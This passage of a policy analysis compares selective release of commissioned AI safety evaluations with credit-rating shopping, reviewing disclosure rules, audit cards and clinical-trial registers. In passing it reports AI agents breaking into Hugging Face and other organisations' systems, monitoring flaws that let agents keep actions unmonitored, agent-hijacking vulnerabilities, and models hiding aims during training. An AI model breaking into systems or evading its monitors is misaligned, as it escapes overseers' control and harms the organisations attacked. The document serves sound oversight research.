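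The METR review is also unusual in showing how criticism changed before publication. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic revised its report during the review and addressed many of METR's objections, and some of the issues in the final version were new, so the drop doesn't show that Anthropic suppressed criticism. Similarly, when a bank shrinks a CDO's AAA tranche to satisfy a rating agency, the agency has no objection left to publish. But readers know the size of the drop only because METR chose to report the earlier totals. METR was also unable to publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions on which it expected its assessment to depend, so readers can't see everything behind the final judgment.

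METR's criticism was also fairly mild. METR called none of its disagreements critical and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the models was low. Publishing a review like that does a developer little harm and may make its own report more convincing. A review that rejected the main conclusion would better test what Anthropic is willing to see published.

Features of the other two cases may have made publication easier. A developer can answer a finding about an early version of a model by pointing to what it changed before release, and a government institute does not depend on the developer for income. If such features help adverse findings get published, those that remain unpublished will more often concern the released version and come from small private evaluators. The three cases involve only Anthropic and OpenAI, so they are poor evidence of how other companies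 treat adverse findings.

No evaluator seems to have publicly identified a case in which a developer blocked publication of a commissioned safety evaluation because of its result. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, since a confidentiality agreement may forbid evaluators to report them.

Even a long list of published adverse findings would not show how many others developers had withheld. Suppose developers commission 100 evaluations, of which 70 go well and 30 go badly, and they publish all the good results and half the bad ones. The public sees 85 results, 15 of them bad. The public would see the same record if developers had commissioned only 85 evaluations, 15 of which went badly, and published them all. To tell the two cases apart, a reader would need to know how many evaluations the developers had commissioned.

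## Where the credit-rating comparison holds and where it fails

Nobody has counted the safety evaluations that AI developers commission, so the case for suspecting selective release depends partly on the comparison with credit ratings. The argument from that comparison has five premises. "Sponsor" here means whoever arranges the assessment, which is the issuer or its bank for a credit rating and the developer for an AI evaluation.

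1. The sponsor sees the result before the public does.
2. The sponsor can stop publication.
3. Outsiders cannot see that it has done so.
4. The sponsor could have asked several evaluators.
5. Readers rely on whatever the sponsor publishes.

Even if all five hold, they establish only that selective release is possible and worthwhile. They say nothing about how often it happens.

### Testing the premises

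The first premise holds in both settings, because a bank learns an agency's provisional grade before hiring the agency, and AI evaluators normally report to the developer before they publish. Charnock and colleagues assume that evaluators will share their full private findings with the developer first, as METR did in its early embedded assessments.

The second premise holds for preliminary ratings, which stay unpublished unless the issuer hires the agency. In AI, it depends on the contract. OpenAI's published clause and Anthropic's terms for its lowest tier of evaluators both require the company's approval for publication, but Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings. OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations, announced in November 2026, seem to fall in between. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that one of the four, Apollo Research,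 can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo makes public. Readers could then learn that Apollo had found a problem but be unable to check how it reached that conclusion.

The third premise holds for dropped ratings, though investors have a clue that readers of AI evaluations lack. Where two ratings are normal, a deal with only one gives investors reason to suspect that another was dropped. There is no customary number of outside evaluations for a new model, so readers can't tell from the count that one is missing.

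Some evaluators can now describe the limits on their work. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers a review by METR and Redwood Research in July and August 2026, separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, but they told readers about this restriction. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its own work at OpenAI. The premise therefore holds for evaluations under full confidentiality or with a silent exit, but only partly for those that the evaluator can announce and describe.

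The fourth premise mostly fails for AI. Moody's, S&P and Fitch can all rate the same bond, but AI evaluators are few and most of them specialise. Developers may soon have even fewer to choose from. Reuters reports that one proposal for protecting trade secrets would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The fifth premise is well supported for credit ratings but only partly supported for AI evaluations. Investors rely on ratings, because ratings affect prices and determine what some funds can buy. There is less evidence that anyone relies on AI evaluations in this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal and policy provisions on evaluation and verification. Ninety provided for self-assessment and only 30 allowed for an independent third party, with some provisions doing both.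 Few decisions therefore depend automatically on an outsider's assessment. Outside reports do influence public debate, however, and readers may be slow to discover that one misled them, because AI assessments can be checked against few outcomes as visible as a bond default.

Without the fourth premise, the comparison gives little reason to expect AI developers to shop among several opinions on the same question. It still gives reason to worry that a developer will withhold a bad result, because that requires only one evaluator and a contract that permits it.

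### Results that do not compete

Ratings of a bond measure the same thing on much the same scale, so a good one can stand in for a bad one. AI evaluations often measure different things, so one can't replace another. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a different task for each of the four organisations working with OpenAI. Apollo is studying whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Goodfire is analysing models during training to find and correct faults. METR is examining alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring, and Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. A good result from Transluce would not make up for a bad one from Apollo.

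A developer therefore gains little by choosing between such results, but each additional subject evaluated gives it another chance of a result it would rather hide. If it commissions one evaluation for each of four dangers, and each evaluation has an independent 20% chance of going badly, it has a 59% chance of at least one bad result. Because the results are independent, readers can't estimate a missing one from the other three, which they could do if all four evaluations measured the same thing.

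Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined. That is sensible, but it also lets a developer give a respectable reason, sometimes sincerely, for leaving out a bad result: the model has changed since the test. Differences between tests thus make shopping for a favorable result less likely, but they make a withheld result harder to detect and more harmful to readers.

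### Developers that can do without an evaluation

Many investors won't buy unrated debt, so an issuer that dislikes one agency's view still needs a rating from another. An AI developer can often launch a model with no outside evaluation. Under one of the safety frameworks graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the developer promises outside stress tests of safeguards only if it decides that a launch warrants them and good testers are available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements partly because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". But OpenAI was under political pressure and had promised independent assessments in a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September.

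This freedom makes selective release less likely, because a developer that fears a bad result can avoid producing one. Readers are no better off, since they learn nothing about the model whether a result is withheld or never produced.

Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. California's new law lets the state designate qualified evaluators but does not require developers to use them. A developer that must have an audit is in much the same position as an issuer that must have a rating. If the developer can also choose the auditor and control publication, an audit requirement could make selective release more common.

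### Few evaluators, some of them unpaid

A rating agency that refused to give a CDO the grade the bank wanted risked losing most of its fee, a risk that an AI evaluator doesn't face if it declines payment. Few evaluators have the same expertise, so a developer that disagrees with one can't easily replace it. Both differences make shopping for favorable results less likely than it is among rating agencies.

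Unpaid evaluators still depend on developers for access, but that is a reason to expect leniency more than selective release.

Some newer arrangements look more like the rating business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, while non-profits in talks about pilots would use their own funding. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. If more large consultancies start evaluating AI, developers will have a wider choice of evaluators, which will themselves have more business at risk.

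Dave and colleagues used their simulated AI market to explore evaluator capture, their term for what happens when an evaluator depends on income from the companies it scores. They cite rating agencies before 2008 as a comparable case. The simulation has six fictional AI companies and runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. In the capture version, a company can pay to submit its model several times in a round, and its best score counts. The fees come out of its research budget, though some companies have extra money from a parent company. Paying also gives a company advance information about how new tests will be scored.

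Dave and colleagues compared this version with an ordinary market, using language models to make the companies' decisions in one set of runs and fixed rules in another. In the language-model runs, capture widened the gap between published scores and customer satisfaction by about 0.01 on the simulation's scale. One company gained about eight percentage points of market share while spending a slightly smaller share of its budget on safety. Capture made the market less concentrated in these runs and more concentrated under fixed rules, though chance could explain the increase under fixed rules.

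The language-model results come from only two pairs of runs, which Dave and colleagues say indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. They also chose settings that favoured a visible effect, making the advance information valuable enough for its influence to stand out from random variation and removing the usual delay in reporting scores.

Even a much larger simulation of this kind could not measure how often real developers withhold results, because none of the fictional companies receives a bad safety finding and decides whether to publish it. The wider gap is expected when only the best of several noisy scores is kept, and its size depends on the fees and limits the researchers chose.

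### Retesting a released model

A rating agency can use public information to issue an unsolicited rating, one that the issuer did not request. Similarly, anyone with access to a released AI model can test it. A developer that withholds a bad result about a released model therefore risks someone else finding the same fault, which makes withholding less attractive.

Tests of released products do find serious faults. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, after its release in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new vulnerabilities. By combining these with a technique for hijacking AI agents, an attacker could take control of the computer systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. The testers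 had early access that helped them understand how the product worked, so an ordinary customer might not have found the attack.

Developers can also control how thorough a retest is. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, they gave each other special access with relaxed safety filters, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The tests found that some of OpenAI's models would give detailed help with drug synthesis and biological weapons. A tester without that access might have measured only how well the filters worked. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, cite research showing that many rigorous audits require more than sending a model questions and reading its answers. They add that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

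Testing a finished model can miss faults that were visible earlier. Charnock and colleagues describe how a model's tendency to pursue hidden aims can grow during training and then stop being visible. Other faults are in the developer's own systems. During its first embedded assessment at Anthropic, METR found one that customers could not have discovered by testing Claude. Changing a single setting could make the company's monitoring software misclassify an AI agent's activity, which greatly reduced the chance that anyone would check it.

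Retesting is therefore a useful check on how released models behave, but it does little to deter developers from withholding results about internal models and safeguards. It also reveals little about selective release. A researcher who finds a fault in a public model cannot tell from the fault alone whether the developer already knew about it, or whether the developer hid a test result or never commissioned a test.

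### Results that lead to repairs

Some unpublished findings protect the public by prompting fixes. In their summer review, METR and Redwood found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have exploited to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it was using, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Preliminary ratings can also lead to improvements, for example when a bank shrinks a CDO's AAA tranche to satisfy a rating agency.

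Fixing the product after a bad result makes withholding that result less harmful if the fix works. But it probably also makes withholding more likely, because the developer can say the result no longer describes its product, and the evaluator may have less reason to insist on publication. Withholding the result is still selective release if the developer would have published a good result from the same early test.

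Repeated testing can also cause the statistical problem that a shortage of evaluators seemed to rule out. A researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before release. Suppose a model succeeds at 50% of dangerous tasks, its score varies from test to test with a standard deviation of six percentage points, and the developer wants a score of 45% or lower. A single test will meet that target about 20% of the time. If the developer makes a repair that has no effect after each failure and tests again, it has a 49% chance of meeting the target within three attempts. Publishing only the last score would make a chance result look like an improvement, even though one honest evaluator ran every test.

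Publishing the scores from before and after the repair would let readers see how many attempts the developer needed. It would also give the developer credit for repairs that worked. A final test on new tasks would help too, because a developer can train a model to pass tasks from earlier tests.

### Selection before commissioning

A developer can also keep bad news from the public by not requesting evaluations that might reveal it. Charnock and colleagues raise this risk for one-off reviews, but they have no figures for how often it happens.

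Developers are well placed to predict what outside evaluators will find because they test their own models first. Suppose 100 developers each have a new model, of which 60 are safe and 40 are not. Their in-house tests give the right answer 80% of the time, and they commission an outside evaluation only if the in-house result is good. Outsiders will then evaluate 48 of the safe models and eight of the unsafe ones, leaving 32 unsafe models without an outside evaluation. If the evaluators make no mistakes and publish everything, 86% of the published results will be good, although only 60% of the models are safe.

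No developer in this example has released results selectively, because none has withheld any. Yet the public record is almost as misleading as if developers had commissioned evaluations of all 100 models and hidden three quarters of the bad results. The comparison with credit ratings holds well here, because bond issuers can also decide not to approach an agency after reading its published criteria or its past ratings of their debt.

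Developers do sometimes ask outsiders to investigate when they expect bad news. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. But both companies had already disclosed the incidents, so they had less to lose from an outside review than a company whose problems were still secret.

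Fixed review dates would stop developers from choosing a convenient moment, but would also give them time to prepare. Charnock and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by events such as a failed safeguard or a large jump in a model's abilities. Outsiders often can't see such events, so they would depend on the developer to report them. Unannounced visits avoid both problems but cost more to arrange, and developers may not accept them voluntarily.

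A developer can steer an invited evaluator away from areas likely to reveal problems. Infobae reports that Apollo's access at OpenAI covers only the models, periods and questions the two sides have agreed on. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow access and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff the company has not approved in advance.

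Narrow limits are reasonable for a pilot, and they don't show that OpenAI was avoiding particular findings. But a developer that wanted to avoid certain findings could set the same limits, and the evaluator might not know what it had missed. Models kept for internal use are especially easy to leave out, because many outside evaluations happen only when a company plans a public release.

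## Rules that make the engagement public

An engagement disclosure rule requires the fact that an assessment took place to be made public, even if the findings are not. A useful disclosure would name the evaluator and the product, and give the subject and dates of the assessment. A findings disclosure rule also requires publication of the grade, score or report itself. Disclosing only the engagement demands less, but it can still counter selective release, because people who know that a result exists have reason to suspect it is bad if it isn't published.

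Applying each rule to the same example shows how much it would reveal. A developer engages three evaluators before launching a model. The first finds that the model's safeguards against hacking work, and the developer publishes that evaluator's report. The second finds that the model deceives users, and the third finds that it gives useful help with biological weapons. The developer publishes neither finding and names neither evaluator. In the financial version, a bank shows a pool of mortgages to three rating agencies. The first will rate 80% of the deal AAA, and the others will rate at most 74% and 70% AAA. The bank hires the first agency and drops the other two.

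### The New York agreements of 2008

Before the financial crisis, a bank could show a pool of mortgages to several rating agencies without paying any of them, because an agency normally earned a fee only if the bank hired it. On 5 June 2008, Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, announced agreements with S&P, Moody's and Fitch to end these "free previews". According to Mondo Visione's *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008), the agencies would charge for reviewing residential mortgage-backed securities whether or not the bank hired them. They would also disclose information about every deal a bank submitted for an initial review, so that investors could tell whether the bank had sought a rating and decided not to use it. *Agencies agree fee reform* reports that any interested party could obtain this information.

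In the test case, all three agencies would disclose that they had reviewed the deal, but only one would rate it. An investor who checked would learn that the other two had seen the mortgages but not rated the deal. In his announcement, Cuomo did not promise that the disclosures would include the agencies' opinions, so the investor might never learn that the two had stopped at 74% and 70%. Without those opinions, the investor might also think that the bank had dropped one of them over its price, or that the agency had turned the work down.

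A bank can't remove itself from an agency's own disclosures, which is a good reason to put the duty to disclose on agencies. But the agreements bound only three agencies. If a bank had approached a smaller agency and disliked its view, investors would have had no way to find out. The agreements also covered only home-loan securities, not CDOs in general, on which the agencies' assumptions had differed widely.

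Legal Newsline's *Credit rating agencies, Cuomo come to understanding* reports that the agencies had six months to carry out the terms, which would run for 42 months. The terms would therefore have expired by mid-2012 at the latest. Cuomo was already speaking of the collapse of the mortgage industry when he announced the terms, so the agencies may have had few new deals to disclose. Nobody seems to have published a check on whether the disclosures were complete, or any evidence that investors used them.

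The change in fees drew immediate criticism. Rhode, in *An agency for change*, reported that some observers thought the proposals did little about the underlying problem of issuers paying for their ratings. A fee for the initial review gives an agency some income even if it holds to a strict opinion, but the agency still has a reason to want the rest of the work. A modest fee also wouldn't stop a bank from shopping for ratings. If each extra opinion cost $50,000, two would cost far less than the roughly $1.5 million that Griffin and colleagues estimated a second AAA rating was worth to the seller of an average-sized CDO.

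OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on the result gives its evaluators similar protection, but it would not prevent the test case, because the developer could still pay all three evaluators and publish only one report.

### The SEC's proposal of 2009

In October 2009 the SEC proposed putting the duty to disclose on issuers. The rule would have applied whenever an issuer or its underwriter used a credit rating to sell securities in an offering registered with the SEC. The issuer would have had to disclose every preliminary rating it had obtained from other agencies for the same class of securities, and any final rating it had obtained but not used. The SEC knew about the New York agreements, but pointed out that its rule would cover every agency and let investors find the information for each offering in one place.

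The proposal went well beyond disclosing the engagement. For each preliminary rating, the issuer would have had to give:

- the agency's name;
- the rating, or the range of ratings the agency had indicated, and where it stood on the agency's scale;
- the date on which the agency conveyed it;
- any important limits on what the rating covered;
- any important differences between the terms the agency had considered and the final terms.

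In the test case, investors would therefore have learned that the bank had dropped two agencies and roughly what each had thought of the deal.

The SEC defined a preliminary rating broadly enough to include an opinion that an agency gave over the telephone, or one on a deal's structure that it gave before the bank had chosen the loans. An issuer would have had to disclose an unwelcome rating even if the deal had changed since, and explain the changes.

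That last provision would be useful for AI because a developer can make the same excuse about a model it has retrained since an evaluation. A system card could list the evaluation of the earlier version and state what the developer had changed. Readers could then judge whether the old finding still mattered.

#### What the proposal left out

Under the SEC's 2009 proposal, an issuer that mentioned no ratings while selling its securities would not have had to disclose any, even if it had obtained several poor ones. A broader SEC proposal in 1994 would have required issuers to disclose any rating obtained from a recognised agency. In 2009 the SEC asked the public whether its narrower requirement might encourage issuers to use and disclose only favourable ratings.

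A trigger based on use would be less likely to deter AI developers from testing, because a developer that makes no public claims about outside evaluations could keep all of them private. Suppose a developer commissions three evaluations, each with an independent 20% chance of going badly. Without a rule, it has at least one good result to publish 99% of the time. With the rule, it can publish freely only if all three go well, which happens 51% of the time. Another 48% of the time, the results are mixed, and the developer must either reveal the bad ones or stop citing the good ones. If it stops citing them, the public no longer sees a misleading selection, but the bad findings stay hidden.

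The proposal also exempted preliminary ratings from the agency that went on to issue the final one. The SEC was concerned that disclosing them would discourage useful discussion between the issuer and the agency it had hired. Suppose the bank in the test case persuades the agency that had stopped at 74% to accept 80%, and then hires it. Investors would not learn of the lower figure, so the rule would do little to expose catering. An AI rule with the same exemption would not require disclosure of how a report changed between the evaluator's first draft and the published version.

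The proposal also excluded most private sales. An issuer that sold securities privately would have had to make the disclosures only if it soon exchanged those securities for nearly identical registered ones. A CDO that a bank sold only to a private group of large investors would not have been covered.

#### Objections and outcome

The SEC raised several objections to its own proposal when it asked for public comment. One was that an agency may give a preliminary rating before it has full information, and investors could mistake that rating for a considered opinion. The SEC suggested that issuers put preliminary ratings under a separate heading and explain their limitations.

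Disclosing only the engagement would avoid publishing a rating based on incomplete information, but it could treat some issuers more harshly. Suppose an agency gave a deal a good preliminary rating and the bank dropped the agency over its fee. Investors who see only that the agency reviewed the deal may suspect a bad rating, and the bank can dispel that suspicion only by publishing the good one. A rule on engagement therefore needs to let the sponsor publish the full result. The SEC was unsure whether rating agencies would object to the disclosure of opinions they had not been paid for, but AI evaluators would probably welcome publication.

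Another worry was that issuers would ask for fewer preliminary ratings and be less open with agencies. Fewer requests could reduce the inflation, by roughly half if issuers stopped at two ratings instead of five and the agencies' errors were independent, even if no investor read the disclosures. The harm would be losing conversations in which an agency points out a weakness and the bank fixes it.

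Smaller agencies might have suffered more. A bank can ask a new agency for an informal view to learn how the agency works, but it may not bother if it has to disclose the answer. The same could happen to a new AI evaluator with untried methods. A developer might let it experiment on an unreleased model, but not if a crude early result, or an unexplained entry in a public list, could count against the model. The rules could let developers label such work as a trial while still requiring them to disclose it. Developers would have to apply the label before the work began, because otherwise they could describe any disappointing evaluation as a trial.

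The SEC also asked whether issuers should disclose their contacts with agencies as a way of revealing preliminary ratings and negotiations. US rules already required sponsors of roll-up transactions, which combine several partnerships into one, to disclose their contacts with outside parties that provided a report, opinion or appraisal on the deal. A rule on contacts avoids arguments over whether a remark on the telephone counted as a rating. But it can produce a long list of trivial conversations, in which an investor cannot easily tell an inquiry about fees from a rejected opinion.

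The 2009 proposal does not seem to have become a rule. The SEC had not acted on its 1994 proposal either, which Moody's and Fitch, among others, had written to it about. Opponents had argued that information about ratings was already widely available, that disclosure would be expensive, and that it might lead investors to rely on ratings even more. Those arguments are much weaker against disclosing dropped ratings, which by definition are not widely available.

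At the time of the 2009 proposal, the SEC adopted a different remedy for certain asset-backed securities. It let agencies that the issuer had not hired use the information the issuer supplied to the hired agency, so that they could publish unsolicited ratings. In the test case, a dropped agency could have told investors itself that only 74% of the deal deserved AAA, but it would have received no fee from the bank and might have lost future business.

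The AI equivalent would be to let other evaluators, which the developer had not hired, test the same unreleased model. This would be harder to arrange, because a bank can share its loan data with another agency at little extra cost, while each additional evaluator needs access to a working model, security checks and several weeks of specialists' time.

### Europe's lists and the US due-diligence rule

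European Union rules, like the New York agreements, make rating agencies responsible for disclosure. An agency must disclose the debt issues it receives for an initial review or a preliminary rating, even if the issuer does not hire it. In the test case, an investor would learn that all three agencies had seen the deal, and could infer from the two missing ratings that the bank had dropped those agencies. As with the New York disclosures, there seems to be no published study of whether agencies report every deal or whether investors look at what they report.

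Since 2014 the United States has had a stricter rule for another kind of outside assessment, which makes public the findings of third-party due diligence reports on the loans behind asset-backed securities. Banks that sell these securities often hire firms to check the loans, for example by comparing the income on a borrower's application with other records. Cuomo's investigation had found that the rating agencies did not see relevant information from these checks, and the 2008 agreements had required banks to share the results with them.

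If the bank in the test case had hired three due-diligence firms instead of three rating agencies, it would have had to tell investors what all three found, not just that it had hired them. A due-diligence report is also more like an AI evaluation than a letter grade is, because the firm examines a sample and reports how many loans have faults, much as an evaluator reports how many dangerous tasks a model completed. A count of faulty loans is easier to publish, though, because it is unlikely to help a criminal.

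### Four levels of disclosure for AI

The most detailed proposals on disclosing AI assessments concern embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of public disclosure.

| Level | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, including whether a review took place | No outside pressure to fix problems |
| Statement that a review occurred | The developer's name, and the purpose and dates of the review | Readers may take participation as a sign of safety |
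| Summary report | The scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers cannot check the evidence |
| Detailed report | Also the methods, supporting evidence and unresolved questions | More work to prepare, and a greater risk of exposing sensitive information |

In the test case, the developer published one evaluator's report and allowed no information about the other two to be released. If it had agreed in advance to publish at least a statement about every review, readers would know that evaluators had also examined deception and biological weapons. They would not know the results, but they could ask the developer for them.

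The minimum level of disclosure has to apply to every engagement, and the developer has to accept it before seeing the results. If the developer can choose how much to disclose after each review, it will publish detailed reports on the successes and say nothing about the failures. Even if it has to choose in advance, it might agree to full reports from evaluators it expects to be favourable and insist on secrecy from those it expects to be critical.

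Charnock and colleagues also describe an exit clause for reviews that would normally lead to a summary or a detailed report. The developer could block publication of the findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the engagement. This reveals more than the silent exit in METR's 2026 pilot. If six companies joined a similar pilot with this exit clause and two blocked their findings, readers would know which two.

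Reluctant developers might agree to take part if they have an exit clause, but the clause helps them most when readers draw no conclusions from its use. If everyone assumes a blocked report is bad, a developer gains little by blocking it and may prefer not to be reviewed at all. Developers will join readily if readers ignore blocked reports, but they can then hide bad results with little consequence. The clause is useful between these extremes, for instance when specialists notice that a report is missing and start asking questions, while the developer avoids the headlines that the findings would have brought.

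Some readers may even take a bare statement such as "An independent organisation reviewed this model for deception" as good news, although it omits the findings. Charnock and colleagues warn about this false sense of security. A better statement would also give the status of the review: under way, finished and published, or finished with the findings withheld. In the test case, the developer would have to state that it had received the deception report and decided not to publish it.

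METR and Redwood Research had a partial guarantee of this kind when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the scope and terms of the engagement. Even if it had redacted everything else, the public would still have learned what the two groups were investigating and under what conditions. The guarantee revealed little in this case because the incident was already public.

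Disclosing the engagement is less informative when evaluators stay for a long time. METR's presence at Anthropic is already public, so disclosing it again would add nothing. If such a team investigated ten safeguards in a year and published findings on only eight, readers who knew about the contract still could not tell that two were missing. A rule for embedded teams would therefore have to cover each investigation rather than each contract. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly, with narrow redaction rights and no power for the developer to block the findings. Regular reports would make it harder to drop an investigation quietly, especially if each report also listed work in progress.

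Summary reports have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss that exposed a serious weakness, but which the developer might want to leave out because it caused no harm. Readers would not know that the incident had happened, even though the evaluator and the engagement were public.

### Opinion shopping and the questions evaluators answer

A voluntary reporting standard could include a question about other engagements, and it would not require a new law. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard set of information to accompany AI evaluations, either as a separate document or as part of a system card. They based it on 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with specialists. It covers the evaluators' identity, scope of work, methods, access and resources, as well as the integrity of the process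 and how others reviewed the results.

Staufer and colleagues include potential "opinion shopping" under integrity. In financial auditing, the term refers to a company looking for an auditor that will accept the accounts it wants to publish. Their checklist includes questions about how the developer found the evaluators, what criteria it used, whether they had conflicts of interest, how it paid them and what limits their contract imposed, but none about whether the developer engaged anyone else.

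In the test case, the evaluator that examined hacking could answer all of those questions truthfully, and readers still wouldn't learn about the other two evaluators, which it might not know about itself. The developer should also be asked which other outside organisations assessed the model and whether each has reported. It could answer in a few lines of its system card without revealing any test methods. It could also lie, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify what a card contains. But a developer that claimed its list was complete could not leave out an evaluator without making a false statement, as it can in an ordinary system card.

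Few reports contain even the information on the checklist. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations, on how fully they described the process behind the results. The average score for integrity was 0.15 out of 2, the lowest of any category. Only three reports included anything about how the organisation chose the evaluators, their conflicts of interest or the contract. Even those tended to describe the people recruited for comparison with the model, not the main evaluation team.

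These scores measure how much a report explains, so a low score is not evidence that a developer shopped for an opinion. Many of the reports may have described the only outside evaluation that was done. But if a report doesn't explain how the developer chose its evaluators, readers cannot rule out shopping. One specialist interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that writers may leave out such details because they are short of time or believe the technical content is enough to show the quality of the work.

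The AI Evaluator Forum has set out minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the outcome. All three evaluators in the test case could meet these conditions. Editorial control would stop the developer from rewriting the deception report, but Charnock and colleagues allow for an exit clause even where the evaluator has that control, so the report might never be read outside the company.

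### Illinois and the European Union

Laws on advanced AI have begun to mention outside evaluators, but a developer can be required to use them without having to disclose each assessment. Illinois' SB 315 requires a large developer to publish a framework that includes its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". Such a description does not have to list particular engagements. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, provides for outside evaluations "when available and feasible", as Charnock and colleagues note. The developer in the test case could publish a similar sentence without ever mentioning the deception and biology evaluators.

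Illinois will require annual audits to check whether the developer has complied with these requirements. An auditor might find the two missing reports in the developer's records. But the audit would be most likely to expose them if the developer had promised in its framework to disclose every outside assessment, because the auditor could then compare that promise with the contracts. Because a developer that promises less has less to comply with, the audit requirement could discourage developers from making such promises unless the law or their customers insist on them.

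The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote a provision that requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The provision makes it harder for a developer to avoid unfavorable results by commissioning no outside evaluation. It doesn't by itself require the developer to publish every evaluator's findings, or to name evaluators whose results the developer would rather not discuss.

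Under the code, regulators may learn more than the public does. Staufer and colleagues examined its third draft, from March 2025, under which developers would submit a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The report would cover the evaluators' expertise and the scope and methods of the evaluations. Evaluators were also expected to have no conflicts of interest, but the draft did not explicitly require developers to report any. If the developer in the test case had to include all three evaluations, the AI Office would learn of the deception and biology findings before most of the model's users did. It could then demand better safeguards, which might matter more to public safety than a published score. But readers of the system card would still see only the reassuring report and would not know about the other two.

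## Registers and pre-registration: the record from clinical trials

Under a rule such as the SEC's 2009 proposal, people who already know the result of an assessment must disclose that it took place. With a register of engagements, the developer or the evaluator enters each commissioned assessment on a public list before either knows the result, so the result can't influence whether the entry appears. Pre-registration covers the content of a study as well as its existence. Researchers deposit their questions, measures and analysis plan before they begin, so readers can later compare the plan with the report.

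Suppose an evaluator tests a model for deception in March and the developer launches the model in May. Under a disclosure rule, the developer would have to mention the test in May, when it knows that the model did badly and may be tempted to leave the test out. With a register, the test would have been listed publicly since February, and readers could see that no report had followed. But if the evaluator measured deception in ten ways and the model did well on four, the developer could still publish a flattering report on only those four. A pre-registered plan would name the main measure, such as the share of 200 conversations in which the model lies about what it has done, and readers would expect to find that figure in the report.

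Having many measures to choose from can produce misleading results even if nobody is dishonest. If a drug has no effect and researchers test it on ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will make the drug look effective.

Medicine has used registers and pre-registration for about two decades. The US government opened its public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. Sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. An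 entry can therefore appear slightly after the trial starts, but should appear well before the result. The entry also lists the outcomes the researchers intend to measure, so it partly serves as pre-registration.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

To measure how much is missing from a public record, researchers need a more complete record to compare it with. For drug trials, they can use the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies send the agency their study plans before the trials start and must report all mid-stage and late-stage trials to win approval, so the files include trials that never reached a journal.

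*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with the published literature. The FDA considered about half of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. Another 23 trials, nearly a third, were never published. Some of the rest were published with more favorable conclusions than the FDA's. Brain Blogger's *Publication Bias in Reporting Drug Efficacy* (2008) reports that 94% of the published trials looked positive.

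The antidepressants worked better than a placebo, but by less than the journals suggested. The average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations of patients' depression scores in the published trials and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The exaggeration also varied between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that switching to the FDA's data reduced the estimated benefit by 10% for fluoxetine and 41% for nefazodone. A doctor who suspected concealment and discounted every drug by the same proportion would have underestimated fluoxetine's benefit and overestimated nefazodone's.

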